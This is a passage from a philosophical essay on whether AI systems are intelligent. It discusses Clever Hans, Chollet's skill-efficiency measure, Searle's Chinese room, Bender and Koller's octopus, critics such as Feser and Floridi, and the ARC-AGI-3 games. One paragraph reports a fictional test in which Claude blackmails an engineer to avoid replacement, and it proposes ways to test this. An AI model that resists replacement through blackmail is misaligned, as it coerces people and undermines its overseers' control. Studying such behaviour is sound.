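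Block also became less confident as his examples became more realistic. One is a computer that holds a complete description of someone's neurons and calculates what that person would say next. He calls this machine "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete. It is much harder to be sure that a machine isn't thinking when its calculations follow every step of a working brain than when it looks things up on a tape.

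### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is a practical example of this worry. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic, and a commission that examined them in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans nearly always got the answer wrong when the questioner did not know it or when Hans could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they moved.

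Hans showed real skill in detecting movements that were too small for the people making them to notice. But his audience credited him with a different skill, and the one he had was useful only when he could see someone who already knew the answer.

Pfungst discovered all this by asking the questions differently, without a theory of horses' minds and without looking inside Hans. Defenders of the capability view can therefore use the case too. Unlike Hans, Block's machine would pass every variation Pfungst could devise within the hour, because its programmers would have prepared for it. The Hans case shows that a good record can mislead when testers have not varied the conditions, but it does not show that two systems with the same abilities could differ in intelligence.

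The assistant might have the same problem as Clever Hans. Suppose the woman always asks, "I can take these together, can't I?", and it always agrees. It will usually be right, because her doctor usually prescribes tablets that are safe together. A colleague could check by asking about the same pair in a worried tone, and then confidently asking about a pair that any pharmacist would refuse to dispense. If its answers follow the tone, it has been responding to the questioner's cues rather than judging whether the tablets are safe together.

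### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

Hans used his shortcut during the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet was more concerned with shortcuts that developers take beforehand. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task, by building in knowledge of the task or training the system on unlimited examples, without making it better at anything new.

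He illustrates this with a very simple program that records situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one on record and repeats the action recorded for it. With enough records, the program could master any video game, although it can barely generalise. It closely resembles Block's table but is slightly more flexible.

Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet wrote before ChatGPT existed and allowed that later systems might generalise better, so his verdict does not necessarily apply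 to them.

Chollet's distinction also explains why people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it, which AI researchers often resent as moving the goalposts. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things, so good chess is evidence of general intelligence in a person. It is not the same evidence in a machine that engineers built to play chess. Chollet compares a finished program to the ink and paper on which someone writes down a proof, where the intelligence belongs to whoever worked out the proof.

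He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some averaging, a system's score on one task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight given to tasks that people value more. "Skill" is how well the system does in new situations after training. "Built-in knowledge" is how much of a good solution it contained at the start. "Experience" is the relevant information it received during training that was new to it.

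Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short on new ones. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the next number, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the old examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. If the shortest rule also worked on all new examples, the difficulty would be 0 and the task would not measure intelligence.

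Now suppose three systems learn to sort a company's invoices into the right accounts, and all of them reach 90 per cent on invoices they have not seen before. Two of them study the same 100 examples. The fast learner picks up everything it needs from the first 10, while the slow learner needs all 100. An engineer has written most of the rules into the third system in advance. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

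| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Program with rules written in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

A customer who only wants sorted invoices could choose any of them, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one and 20 times as intelligent as the program. The program scores so low because the engineer's rules count as built-in knowledge and also leave it very little to generalise. Block's machine would score zero because it starts with the complete solution and has nothing to learn.

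Nobody can compute this measure exactly, for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's. Unlike them, Chollet does not try to measure intelligence across all possible environments. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus, and Chollet expects human minds to be general only in this limited way. He therefore argues that a fair comparison between people and machines should use tasks suited to people and assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to meet these requirements.

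### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a measure of intelligence. In a passage that the philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes on Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. They conclude that two systems can differ in how efficiently they learn without differing in intelligence.

They are plainly right that a captain picking a chess team for Saturday has no reason to care how long each player took to learn. But Chollet would agree, because this is why he separates skill from intelligence. If the captain needed someone to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, it would make sense to ask the player who had mastered chess in a year. The example refutes Chollet's view only if being intelligent at chess means nothing more than being good at it, which is the point in dispute.

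The example is more troublesome for him if the slow master had a bad teacher for nine years and both masters now pick up new games equally fast. The ten years are then evidence about her past, but very little evidence about her present intelligence. A measure of intelligence should describe how well someone can learn now.

The same question arises for language models, because they learn in two ways. Engineers first train them on enormous amounts of text, and a finished model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. In Chollet's formal account, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is its product. But one could also treat the finished model as the learner and count what it gained from training as built-in knowledge. Only knowledge relevant to the task would then count against it. If the assistant learns the invoice format of the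 woman's company from three examples, it deserves a good score on that task if the format is unlike anything in the training text. It deserves a poor score if the text included thousands of similar formats, and customers rarely know whether it did.

Freschi objects to the chess comparison for a different reason. Infants learn a language from far less material than models do, so she thinks the two must be doing different things, with infants recognising patterns and models relying on sheer quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepts the difference in quantity but doubts that it makes the two processes incommensurable. One might also argue that millions of years of evolution have helped infants. Chollet answers that evolution passes on information very slowly and can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. It may therefore have given infants a good way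 of learning English, but it cannot have given them the language itself.

### Doing more with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also connect intelligence with efficiency, but they consider the ideas a system uses as well as how fast it learns. They begin with the common claim among AI researchers that new abilities "emerge" as models grow. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with six billion adjustable numbers got 1 per cent right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

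Krakauer and colleagues think an ability of a language model is emergent only if the network has formed compact internal concepts and uses them to get its answers. They take this standard from physics, where a property emerges when a simpler description lets people ignore the details underneath. An engineer, for example, can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following a single molecule. A rising score, even one that jumps suddenly, can't show that a model meets this standard, since the model may have memorised similar examples. A sudden jump may also be an effect of the scoring, because other researchers found that some of these abilities improve smoothly under a finer-grained measure.

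Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it produces its results. In one study, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello formed an internal representation of the board. This seemed to be a clear case of a compact concept, but another study described what the model had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues treat the question as open.

They then argue that even emergent capabilities would not amount to intelligence. A calculator contains several efficient methods for doing arithmetic, but it cannot notice that one of them resembles another or adapt it to a new purpose. Physicists did this when they took the idea that a force weakens with the square of distance, which they had used for gravity, and applied it to electricity. Gifted mathematicians, too, are usually poor at calculation but very good at analogies. Krakauer and colleagues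 call reusing ideas in this way doing "more with less", and contrast it with doing "more with more", which means adding another method for every new kind of problem.

People can also pass such ideas on with little effort. In an experiment that Krakauer and colleagues cite, monkeys and people learned to associate pairs of symbols. Both could form the same pattern of brain activity by trial and error, but people could also form it within minutes when somebody explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model. Models readily change their behavior when a user gives them instructions, but it isn't yet known whether anything comparable happens inside them.

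This account explains well what a calculator lacks, but it is less convincing about language models. Krakauer and colleagues say there is little reason to expect intelligence from these models, because developers have trained them only to increase their capabilities. But evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and intelligence appeared anyway, so training for capability could also produce it.

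"Less" is also ambiguous, since it can mean less energy, fewer examples or fewer ideas, and a system may use little of one and a lot of another. Newton explained the motions of the planets with few ideas, but took years to find them. A language model might likewise need huge amounts of text and electricity to arrive at a compact idea. If compact ideas are what matter, using a lot of electricity is poor evidence that a model lacks them.

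In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do and how researchers could better measure machine cognition.

### Evidence of intelligence, or part of it

People who say that process matters may mean that the process is evidence of intelligence, because knowing how a system works helps predict what it will do in untested cases. Or they may mean that the right process is part of what intelligence is, so that two systems could respond identically in every possible case and only one of them be intelligent.

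Suppose, though it is impossible, that the assistant would answer correctly about every possible combination of drugs. The woman would then have no reason to look inside it if she cares about its workings only as evidence of whether its answers will be right. But if she thinks the right process is part of intelligence, she would still have to look before calling it intelligent.

Clever Hans and Maudlin's comparison with imitation fruit support only the claim about evidence. Maudlin's look-up table and Block's machine are meant to support the stronger claim that process is part of intelligence itself. Maudlin makes both kinds of argument in a single comment, but one can easily accept his point about fruit without accepting his conclusion about the table.

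Chollet builds the history of learning into his definition, but he presents it as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be just as valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue commenting on his paper, is more cautious. One speaker doubts that intelligence is nothing more than efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, which would make efficiency evidence of intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues, by contrast, write that intelligence is "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability".

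The claim about evidence is well supported, and people who hold the capability view can accept it while keeping their view. The stronger claim is harder to apply, even for someone Block has convinced. He shows that one extremely simple process is not enough for intelligence, but a language model does not use that process, and he doesn't say which processes would be enough. He also wasn't sure what he would say about human intelligence if people turned out to work like his machine.

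Philosophers mostly agree that behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent. In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston thinks that looking inside achieves little without a clear idea of what intelligence is. An engineer who opened up the assistant would find billions of numbers and would need to know what to look for. The sceptical colleague therefore has to name something that intelligence requires and show that the assistant lacks it. Many critics, including the philosopher John Searle, have named understanding.

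## The view that intelligence needs understanding and purposes of one's own

The sceptical colleague might say that the assistant doesn't know what a tablet is, that it doesn't care whether the woman gets well, or that it only imitates thinking. People often make these complaints together, but they are about different things. A machine could know what a tablet is without caring whether the woman gets well. Evidence that it did care might still not satisfy someone who thinks computers are the wrong kind of thing to have an intellect.

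### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contains the best-known argument that a machine can converse without understanding. Searle accepted that computers are useful for studying the mind, but he argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands.

His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers will say no, although that isn't in the story. The program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

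Searle imagines doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols by their shapes alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
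4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. He gets so good at this that his answers match a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about English stories, and both sets of answers look equally good to anyone outside. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He says a computer's understanding of a story is zero, not partial like his understanding of German.

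Searle's argument, unlike Block's about the look-up machine, applies to every program, however complicated, because a person could always follow the rules without learning what the symbols mean. Searle thinks programs lack intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains as the power of minds to be about things. For example, the symbol for "hamburger" is not about anything to the man in the room.

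Some researchers replied that Searle is part of a larger system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He added that the only reason to believe in a second, Chinese-speaking system inside him is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

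However, another reason may be that the answers aren't Searle's own. If someone asked him in Chinese whether he liked hamburgers, the rules might make him say yes even if he hated them. A good program would give answers that expressed a consistent set of tastes and opinions, none of them his. This doesn't prove that the memorised system understands anything, but the example supports "I don't understand Chinese" much better than "nothing in me understands Chinese".

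Other researchers suggested putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle replied that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This answer has the same weakness as his answer about the larger system, because he infers that the whole robot lacks understanding from the fact that one component lacks it.

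Searle gave a similar reply to the suggestion that a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. He imagined a man turning valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thought brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, which a simulation leaves out. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have such powers too. He also agreed that a machine can think, since he regarded people as thinking machines.

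No conversation could show that a machine met Searle's condition, because the room already passes every conversational test. He did say that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to believe it had a mind until one learned that a program explained its behaviour. A tester would also have to find out whether the machine had the right causal powers, and Searle didn't say what they are. He compared the question to whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But chemists can settle that by measuring the sugar a process makes. The obvious way to test for understanding is to measure what the system can do with the language, and Searle has ruled that out.

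The example is persuasive partly because readers imagine being in the room and notice that they would not feel that they understood anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. For such a person, the lack of feeling that readers imagine is weak evidence that nothing in the room understands.

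### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Searle supposes that the answers are perfect, but Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller think that answers produced without meaning would eventually go wrong. Their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) uses "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. "Meaning" is the relation between a form and what someone uses it to communicate, and understanding is working out from the form what that person wants to communicate. A man who says "Open the window!" wants to communicate something about a window, which is not a piece of language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its training data does not contain it.

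They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar wording, so it sends that, and A may be quite satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and Bender and Koller remark that A would now discover the deception if A survived the bear.

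On their account, A was fooled because she made sense of the replies herself. English sentences usually come from people who want to say something, so she assumed these did too and guessed what the writer meant. This also explains why ELIZA's users found so much in its replies. It explains well how readers can find a mind that isn't there, but readers interpret sentences written by people in the same way, so we can't use it to tell which sentences have a mind behind them.

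Bender and Koller predict failure, so their version can be tested, unlike Searle's. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now answer such requests much more sensibly. This doesn't necessarily show that a system can learn meaning from form, because Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and most current chatbots have had other training.

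Bender and Koller give an example from programming, in which engineers train a model on every Java program on GitHub and then ask it what a particular program will output. They call the test ridiculous because the model has never seen what any program does when it runs. They concede that some of the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner that could interpret these might conceivably learn what Java means. Developers now train models by running the code they write and rewarding them when it works, which supplies much of the missing evidence of what programs do. Bender and Koller could therefore be right about the octopus and still have no objection to saying that the assistant understands the billing program. The tablets are a harder case, because nothing in the assistant's training corresponds to swallowing one.

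Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a word more readily from someone who is paying attention to the same object. This is weak evidence about machines, because they learn German grammar from text that a toddler couldn't learn from.

Bender and Koller acknowledge another possible difficulty. Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. If such programs became as good as those trained on translations, they say, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who gives that answer each time a machine succeeds will end up close to Searle's position, with a condition for understanding that no performance can meet.

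They do suggest that reliably matching words to things would count. A system that did this would have something the octopus lacks, since the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Chen and colleagues require less. In a passage quoted by Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, they say that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Hasan points out that this conflicts with Searle's argument and that Chen and colleagues don't address the conflict. In Searle's argument, the man in the room could correctly answer what the customer would have done if the hamburger had been perfect, without understanding the question or the answer.

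### Borrowed contact with the world

Many chatbots now accept photographs, so the woman can send the assistant a picture of a tablet and ask what it is. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) deny that the picture gives the assistant any contact with tablets. They are addressing the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be connected to the things they stand for. For example, nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese.

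One argument starts from two ways a person can get an answer. She can read what other people have written or prompt a model, and in both cases she interprets the result. She also has direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. The model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and it can repeat this usefully because the people who wrote it had already connected the words to a city. It therefore gets round the problem of connecting words to the world, known as the grounding problem, without solving it.

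Floridi and colleagues state precisely when the borrowing works. For a person in situation h, let P<sub>human</sub>(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed human could draw from reliable texts, and P<sub>AI</sub>(h) the set of claims that the person reads in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h)

which means that it contains no claim the texts don't support. When Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, it failed this condition. It would have failed even if it had described the real policy as well, because one unsupported claim is enough.

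This is a useful definition of reliability, but it can't distinguish systems that understand from those that don't. A pharmacist who repeats an error from a respected textbook may meet it, while one who discovers a new drug interaction in her own patients doesn't meet it until someone publishes her finding.

The case against the assistant therefore rests on its lack of experience. Floridi and colleagues argue that a photograph is a representation that people made with a device, and that even a robot only processes data from its sensors. But human eyes also turn light into signals, and the brain has no direct contact with objects either. They reply that human perception is richer and more continuous, and that people experience the world as well as representing it. Better sensors should help gradually if richness is what counts, but they may not help at all if only experience counts, and in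 that case a tester would first need a way to detect experience. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether some future machine could be connected to the world closely enough.

### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland thought the assistant would still lack something even if it knew what a tablet is, because computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of being enlarged or diminished by what happens to them. Guilt, shame and embarrassment depend on such a sense, and only someone who knows what those feelings are like can understand some stories. In his example, someone translating an anecdote into German has to see why the incident was embarrassing.

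On this view, the ability to process language cannot work without the emotions. The translation example makes this bold claim partly testable. If a model translates embarrassing anecdotes as well as a good human translator does, then either it has the sense of self that Haugeland described or translation doesn't require one. The second seems much more likely, because people can learn from books which situations others find humiliating, and models are trained on a great many books.

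Haugeland's complaint is more persuasive as a claim about responsibility than as a prediction about translation. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed it this way in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contrasts reckoning with judgment. Haugeland traces the idea that thought is computation to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning." For Smith, reckoning is calculation with representations, and today's systems are extremely good at it. Judgment also requires a commitment to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it.

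If the woman's file lists her weight as 700 kilograms, a doctor corrects the file rather than working out a dose for that weight, because she knows the file is supposed to be true of a patient. An assistant might well query the number too, but Smith would question whether it does so because the patient matters to it or because such numbers are rare in medical records.

The condition is fairly weak, since it requires that the system care about something but not that it be kind. Many brilliant people are indifferent to those they help. A surgeon may care nothing for her patients and operate superbly for the money, and she still meets the condition because something is at stake for her.

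*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* calls it ironic that philosophers once denied that animals had minds because animals couldn't do things like mathematics, while many now deny that machines have minds because machines lack emotion and perception, which animals have. This history suggests that people choose their standard for having a mind to fit a conclusion they already hold, although a standard chosen for a bad reason can still be the right one.

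### Whose goals an agent has

An agent does have goals of a sort. If the company tells the assistant to reduce its unpaid bills, the assistant may decide to start with the customers who owe most. A critic can reply that this sub-goal means nothing apart from the goal the company set. If the manager withdraws the instruction, the assistant no longer has any reason to look for those customers. Employees also take their tasks from managers, but an employee who is repeatedly asked why she does something will eventually mention a thing she wants for herself, such as a pension, while the assistant's reasons end with what somebody else wants.

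The origin of a goal can't decide whether it is a system's own, since evolution and parents gave people many of theirs. One sign that a goal now belongs to the system would be that it persists when the instructions change. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* mentions a possible example, a fictional scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude could either accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer to prevent it, and chose blackmail. One commenter on Daily Nous took such cases as plausible signs of agency, while another answered that a chatbot playing a part produces text that suits the part. To choose between these explanations, a tester could reword the story, remove the hints of drama and see whether the model still protected itself even when this hindered its assigned task. If it no longer did, its preference for survival probably came from the story.

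Tim Crane, a philosopher at the Central European University, objects that computers' goals are too definite, whereas Haugeland complains that nothing matters to them. In a debate reported in Kurier's *Kann KI denken?*, Crane argued that AGI is impossible in principle because a computer program always needs a defined goal and general intelligence has none. In his view, part of what makes intelligence general is that it can't be reduced to a single task.

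His opponent, Simon Rippon, replied that engineers now train such systems with feedback instead of programming them step by step, and that nobody has to define intelligence exactly to recognise intelligent behaviour. His point about training is a good answer. Engineers train a language model mostly to predict text, yet the finished model can draft a letter to a landlord or repair billing code, though nobody listed these tasks as goals. Crane may have shown that nobody can write general intelligence from a specification, but he has not shown that nobody can produce it by training a system for a different goal.

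The second half assumes the capability view. Crane objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Rippon pointed out that much of human intelligence is unconscious too, which weakens any demand that a machine think consciously at every step but doesn't show that unconscious processing is enough by itself.

### Imitation and the real thing

Some critics think that better sensors and firmer goals would not help, because a computer is the wrong kind of thing to have an intellect. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, says that they never distinguish intelligence from its imitation. Edward Feser, a philosopher who draws on medieval Scholastic thought, finds three faults in their definition:

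- It is circular. It refers to "cognitive" tasks, and that word commonly means "requiring intelligence".
- It is too broad. A miner who defined gold as a yellowish metal could "prove" that his pyrite was gold.
- It confuses what intelligence is with what follows from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its composition, but being clear and liquid is not what makes it water.

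Feser holds that intelligence consists of the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. A doctor, for example, has the concept of a drug interaction, judges that two particular tablets interact, and concludes that the patient shouldn't take both. Skill at mathematics, language and science follows from these abilities, though illness or immaturity can prevent it from showing.

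Chen and colleagues could avoid the charge of circularity by listing the tasks. The comparison with gold is a more serious objection, but long before anyone knew what gold was made of, miners could tell it from pyrite by hammering it, because gold flattens and pyrite shatters. If intelligence and its imitation differ, one would like to know what test tells them apart.

Feser doesn't offer one, and he thinks he doesn't need to. He compares AI to stage magic. Audiences know Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however good the show, because they use sleight of hand. In the same way, he argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. Maudlin treats the question as a matter of inference from evidence, but Feser says it is a conceptual point about the methods computers use.

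Magicians know how their tricks work, but Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, as saying of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Feser could answer that he knows the general kind of method, if not the details. But neurons also respond only to the physical and chemical properties of the signals that reach them. If that rules out grasping meaning, then brains can't grasp it either. Feser can accept this because he holds that the human intellect is not wholly material, but readers who think that brains do the thinking have no reason to agree with him.

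He also treats evidence unevenly. He says a program that misreads an unusual use of the word "love" doesn't understand, but that engineers who fix the problem have only made the simulation more convincing. It is hard to see why failure should count against understanding if success can't count in its favour.

One reader of Feser's blog asked him to name something specific that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never do. Another suggested that a computer that made revolutionary discoveries without human help would refute him. A third defended him by saying that the quality of the simulation was irrelevant. If the third reader is right, no observation could show that a machine met Feser's condition, and his view has no consequences for what the assistant will get right or wrong.

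The distinction between doing and imitating also seems to disappear for some activities. A robotics group at Brown University (2026) calls language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and says that they are not truly intelligent. But a calculator that adds up the company's invoices produces a real total. Feser would say that it only mimics arithmetic, and that may be true of its inner workings, but the company can still use the total to pay its suppliers. An apology, however, is a sham unless someone is sorry. So the distinction may matter a great deal for the letters to the landlord and very little for the billing.

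### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, accepts that these systems can do a great deal but does not call them intelligent. He has argued since 2023 that AI is agency without intelligence, and that engineers have separated the ability to complete a task from the need to be intelligent while doing it. In 2025 he defended this view by arguing that agency can take many forms and that AI is a new one. He, Jia and Tohmé likewise write that language models may be a new kind of "stochastic agents", whose behaviour is partly random, but that they are not knowers.

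One reason is the lack of direct experience. Another, closer to Smith's idea of judgment, is the lack of commitment to what one says. A person who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is responsible for the claim and can be asked for her reasons. Floridi and colleagues say that a model makes no such commitment, so it cannot lie as people do. In their view, human feedback during training doesn't change this, because it adjusts the model's numbers without giving the model a reason that it could accept or reject.

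This position lets people take AI seriously without calling it intelligent. They also don't have to belittle each new achievement, because Floridi expected AI to succeed without intelligence.

However, the condition about responsibility is hard to use as a test. A tester could check whether the assistant gives reasons when challenged, keeps to what it said and withdraws claims it can't defend, and systems may improve at these things. But being responsible also depends on how other people treat the speaker. In the refund case, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. A future legislature could make software answerable for its own statements, perhaps by requiring it to hold insurance, without changing anything inside the software.

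### The oracle, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues use examples to argue that intelligence doesn't require purposes of one's own or a body. The Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that speaks only when asked a question, would be intelligent if its answers were accurate. A brain kept alive in a vat would also be intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

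Will Conner, a Daily Nous commenter who stressed that he is no expert, found these replies hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example is only an assertion that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues add that autonomy is not part of what intelligence is, but Conner points out that it could still be a necessary condition, just as a rose needs water even though being watered is not part of what a rose is.

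The examples also bear very differently on the conditions that critics have proposed:

| Condition | Oracle | Brain in a vat | Hawking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal powers like a brain's (Searle) | Unknown | Meets it | Met it |
| Words learned in contact with things (Bender and Koller) | Depends on how it learned | Meets it if it once had a body | Met it |
| Something at stake (Haugeland and Smith) | Not if it is indifferent to its answers | Probably meets it | Met it |
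| Concepts and reasoning (Feser) | Not if it only simulates them | Meets it if it can still think | Met it |

Hawking's case doesn't answer any of these critics. He had a body, a childhood and strong ambitions, and Conner rightly objects to grouping him with a brain in a vat. His case shows that intelligence doesn't require moving one's limbs, which hardly anyone disputes. The brain in a vat is a slightly stronger example because it has no body at all, but readers usually imagine that it learned words and formed wishes before it was removed from one. A brain that had grown in the vat without ever receiving a signal would be a fairer comparison with a model, and few people would be confident that it was intelligent.

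The oracle is the only example that tests the disputed point, and whether it seems intelligent depends on what readers picture. Those who imagine a priestess who knows the answers and waits for questions will call her intelligent, because they have already pictured a mind. Chen and colleagues also need to persuade readers who imagine only a slot that returns correct answers, which is all an observer outside Searle's Chinese room would see. The example gives those readers no new reason to call the oracle intelligent.

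Conner also doubts that critics who require a body are biased towards humans. As he understands them, they require a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, but they don't require a human body or think that bodies have special metaphysical importance. The feedback condition is reasonable and much easier to test than Searle's or Feser's, and software can partly meet it. When the assistant changes the billing program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else, it is adapting to feedback, though from a very narrow environment.

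Conner suggests that if his conditions are right, language models could not be generally intelligent even in principle. That seems too strong. It may be true of a model that only answers questions, but engineers can connect the same model to tools, a memory and a stream of new events. Researchers can then test whether the resulting system forms sensible goals in a situation nobody had prepared it for.

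## What tests and studies of current systems show

Conner's condition that an intelligent system should form sensible goals in unfamiliar situations can be tested. Testers began checking a simple version of it in March 2026, using video games without instructions. The best score rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months, so both sides can cite a result that suits them. A fair reading has to start with what someone holding each view would have expected.

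### What each view predicts

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, as a definition of intelligence | Nothing beyond the scores themselves | No score |
| Capability, as evidence of intelligence | A system with a broad record of success also does well on tasks unlike any it trained on | Systems that keep passing broad tests and keep failing easy, unfamiliar tasks |
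| Process, as evidence of intelligence | Knowing how a system works shows where it will fail | Inspections that add nothing to what more testing would reveal |
| Process, as part of intelligence | Nothing about scores | No score, though a look inside could show that a given system has the right process |
| Purpose | Little, on Searle's or Feser's version; failure where training supplies no meaning or nobody sets a goal, on Bender and Koller's or Conner's | Success in those cases |

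A system's bad test result doesn't necessarily count against the capability view. If the woman's assistant failed at every unfamiliar task, a defender of the view could say that it wasn't intelligent yet. The view would be in doubt only if the failures continued while the assistant's scores on broad tests stayed high, because good performance would then be poor evidence of general ability.

Searle and Feser risk nothing here, since neither treats a computer's good answers as a sign that it understands.

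### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games. The games test how efficiently a system learns something new, which is what Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, thinks intelligence is.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which object it controls or what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as flowers, so knowledge of human culture helps little.

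Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ system's actions)²

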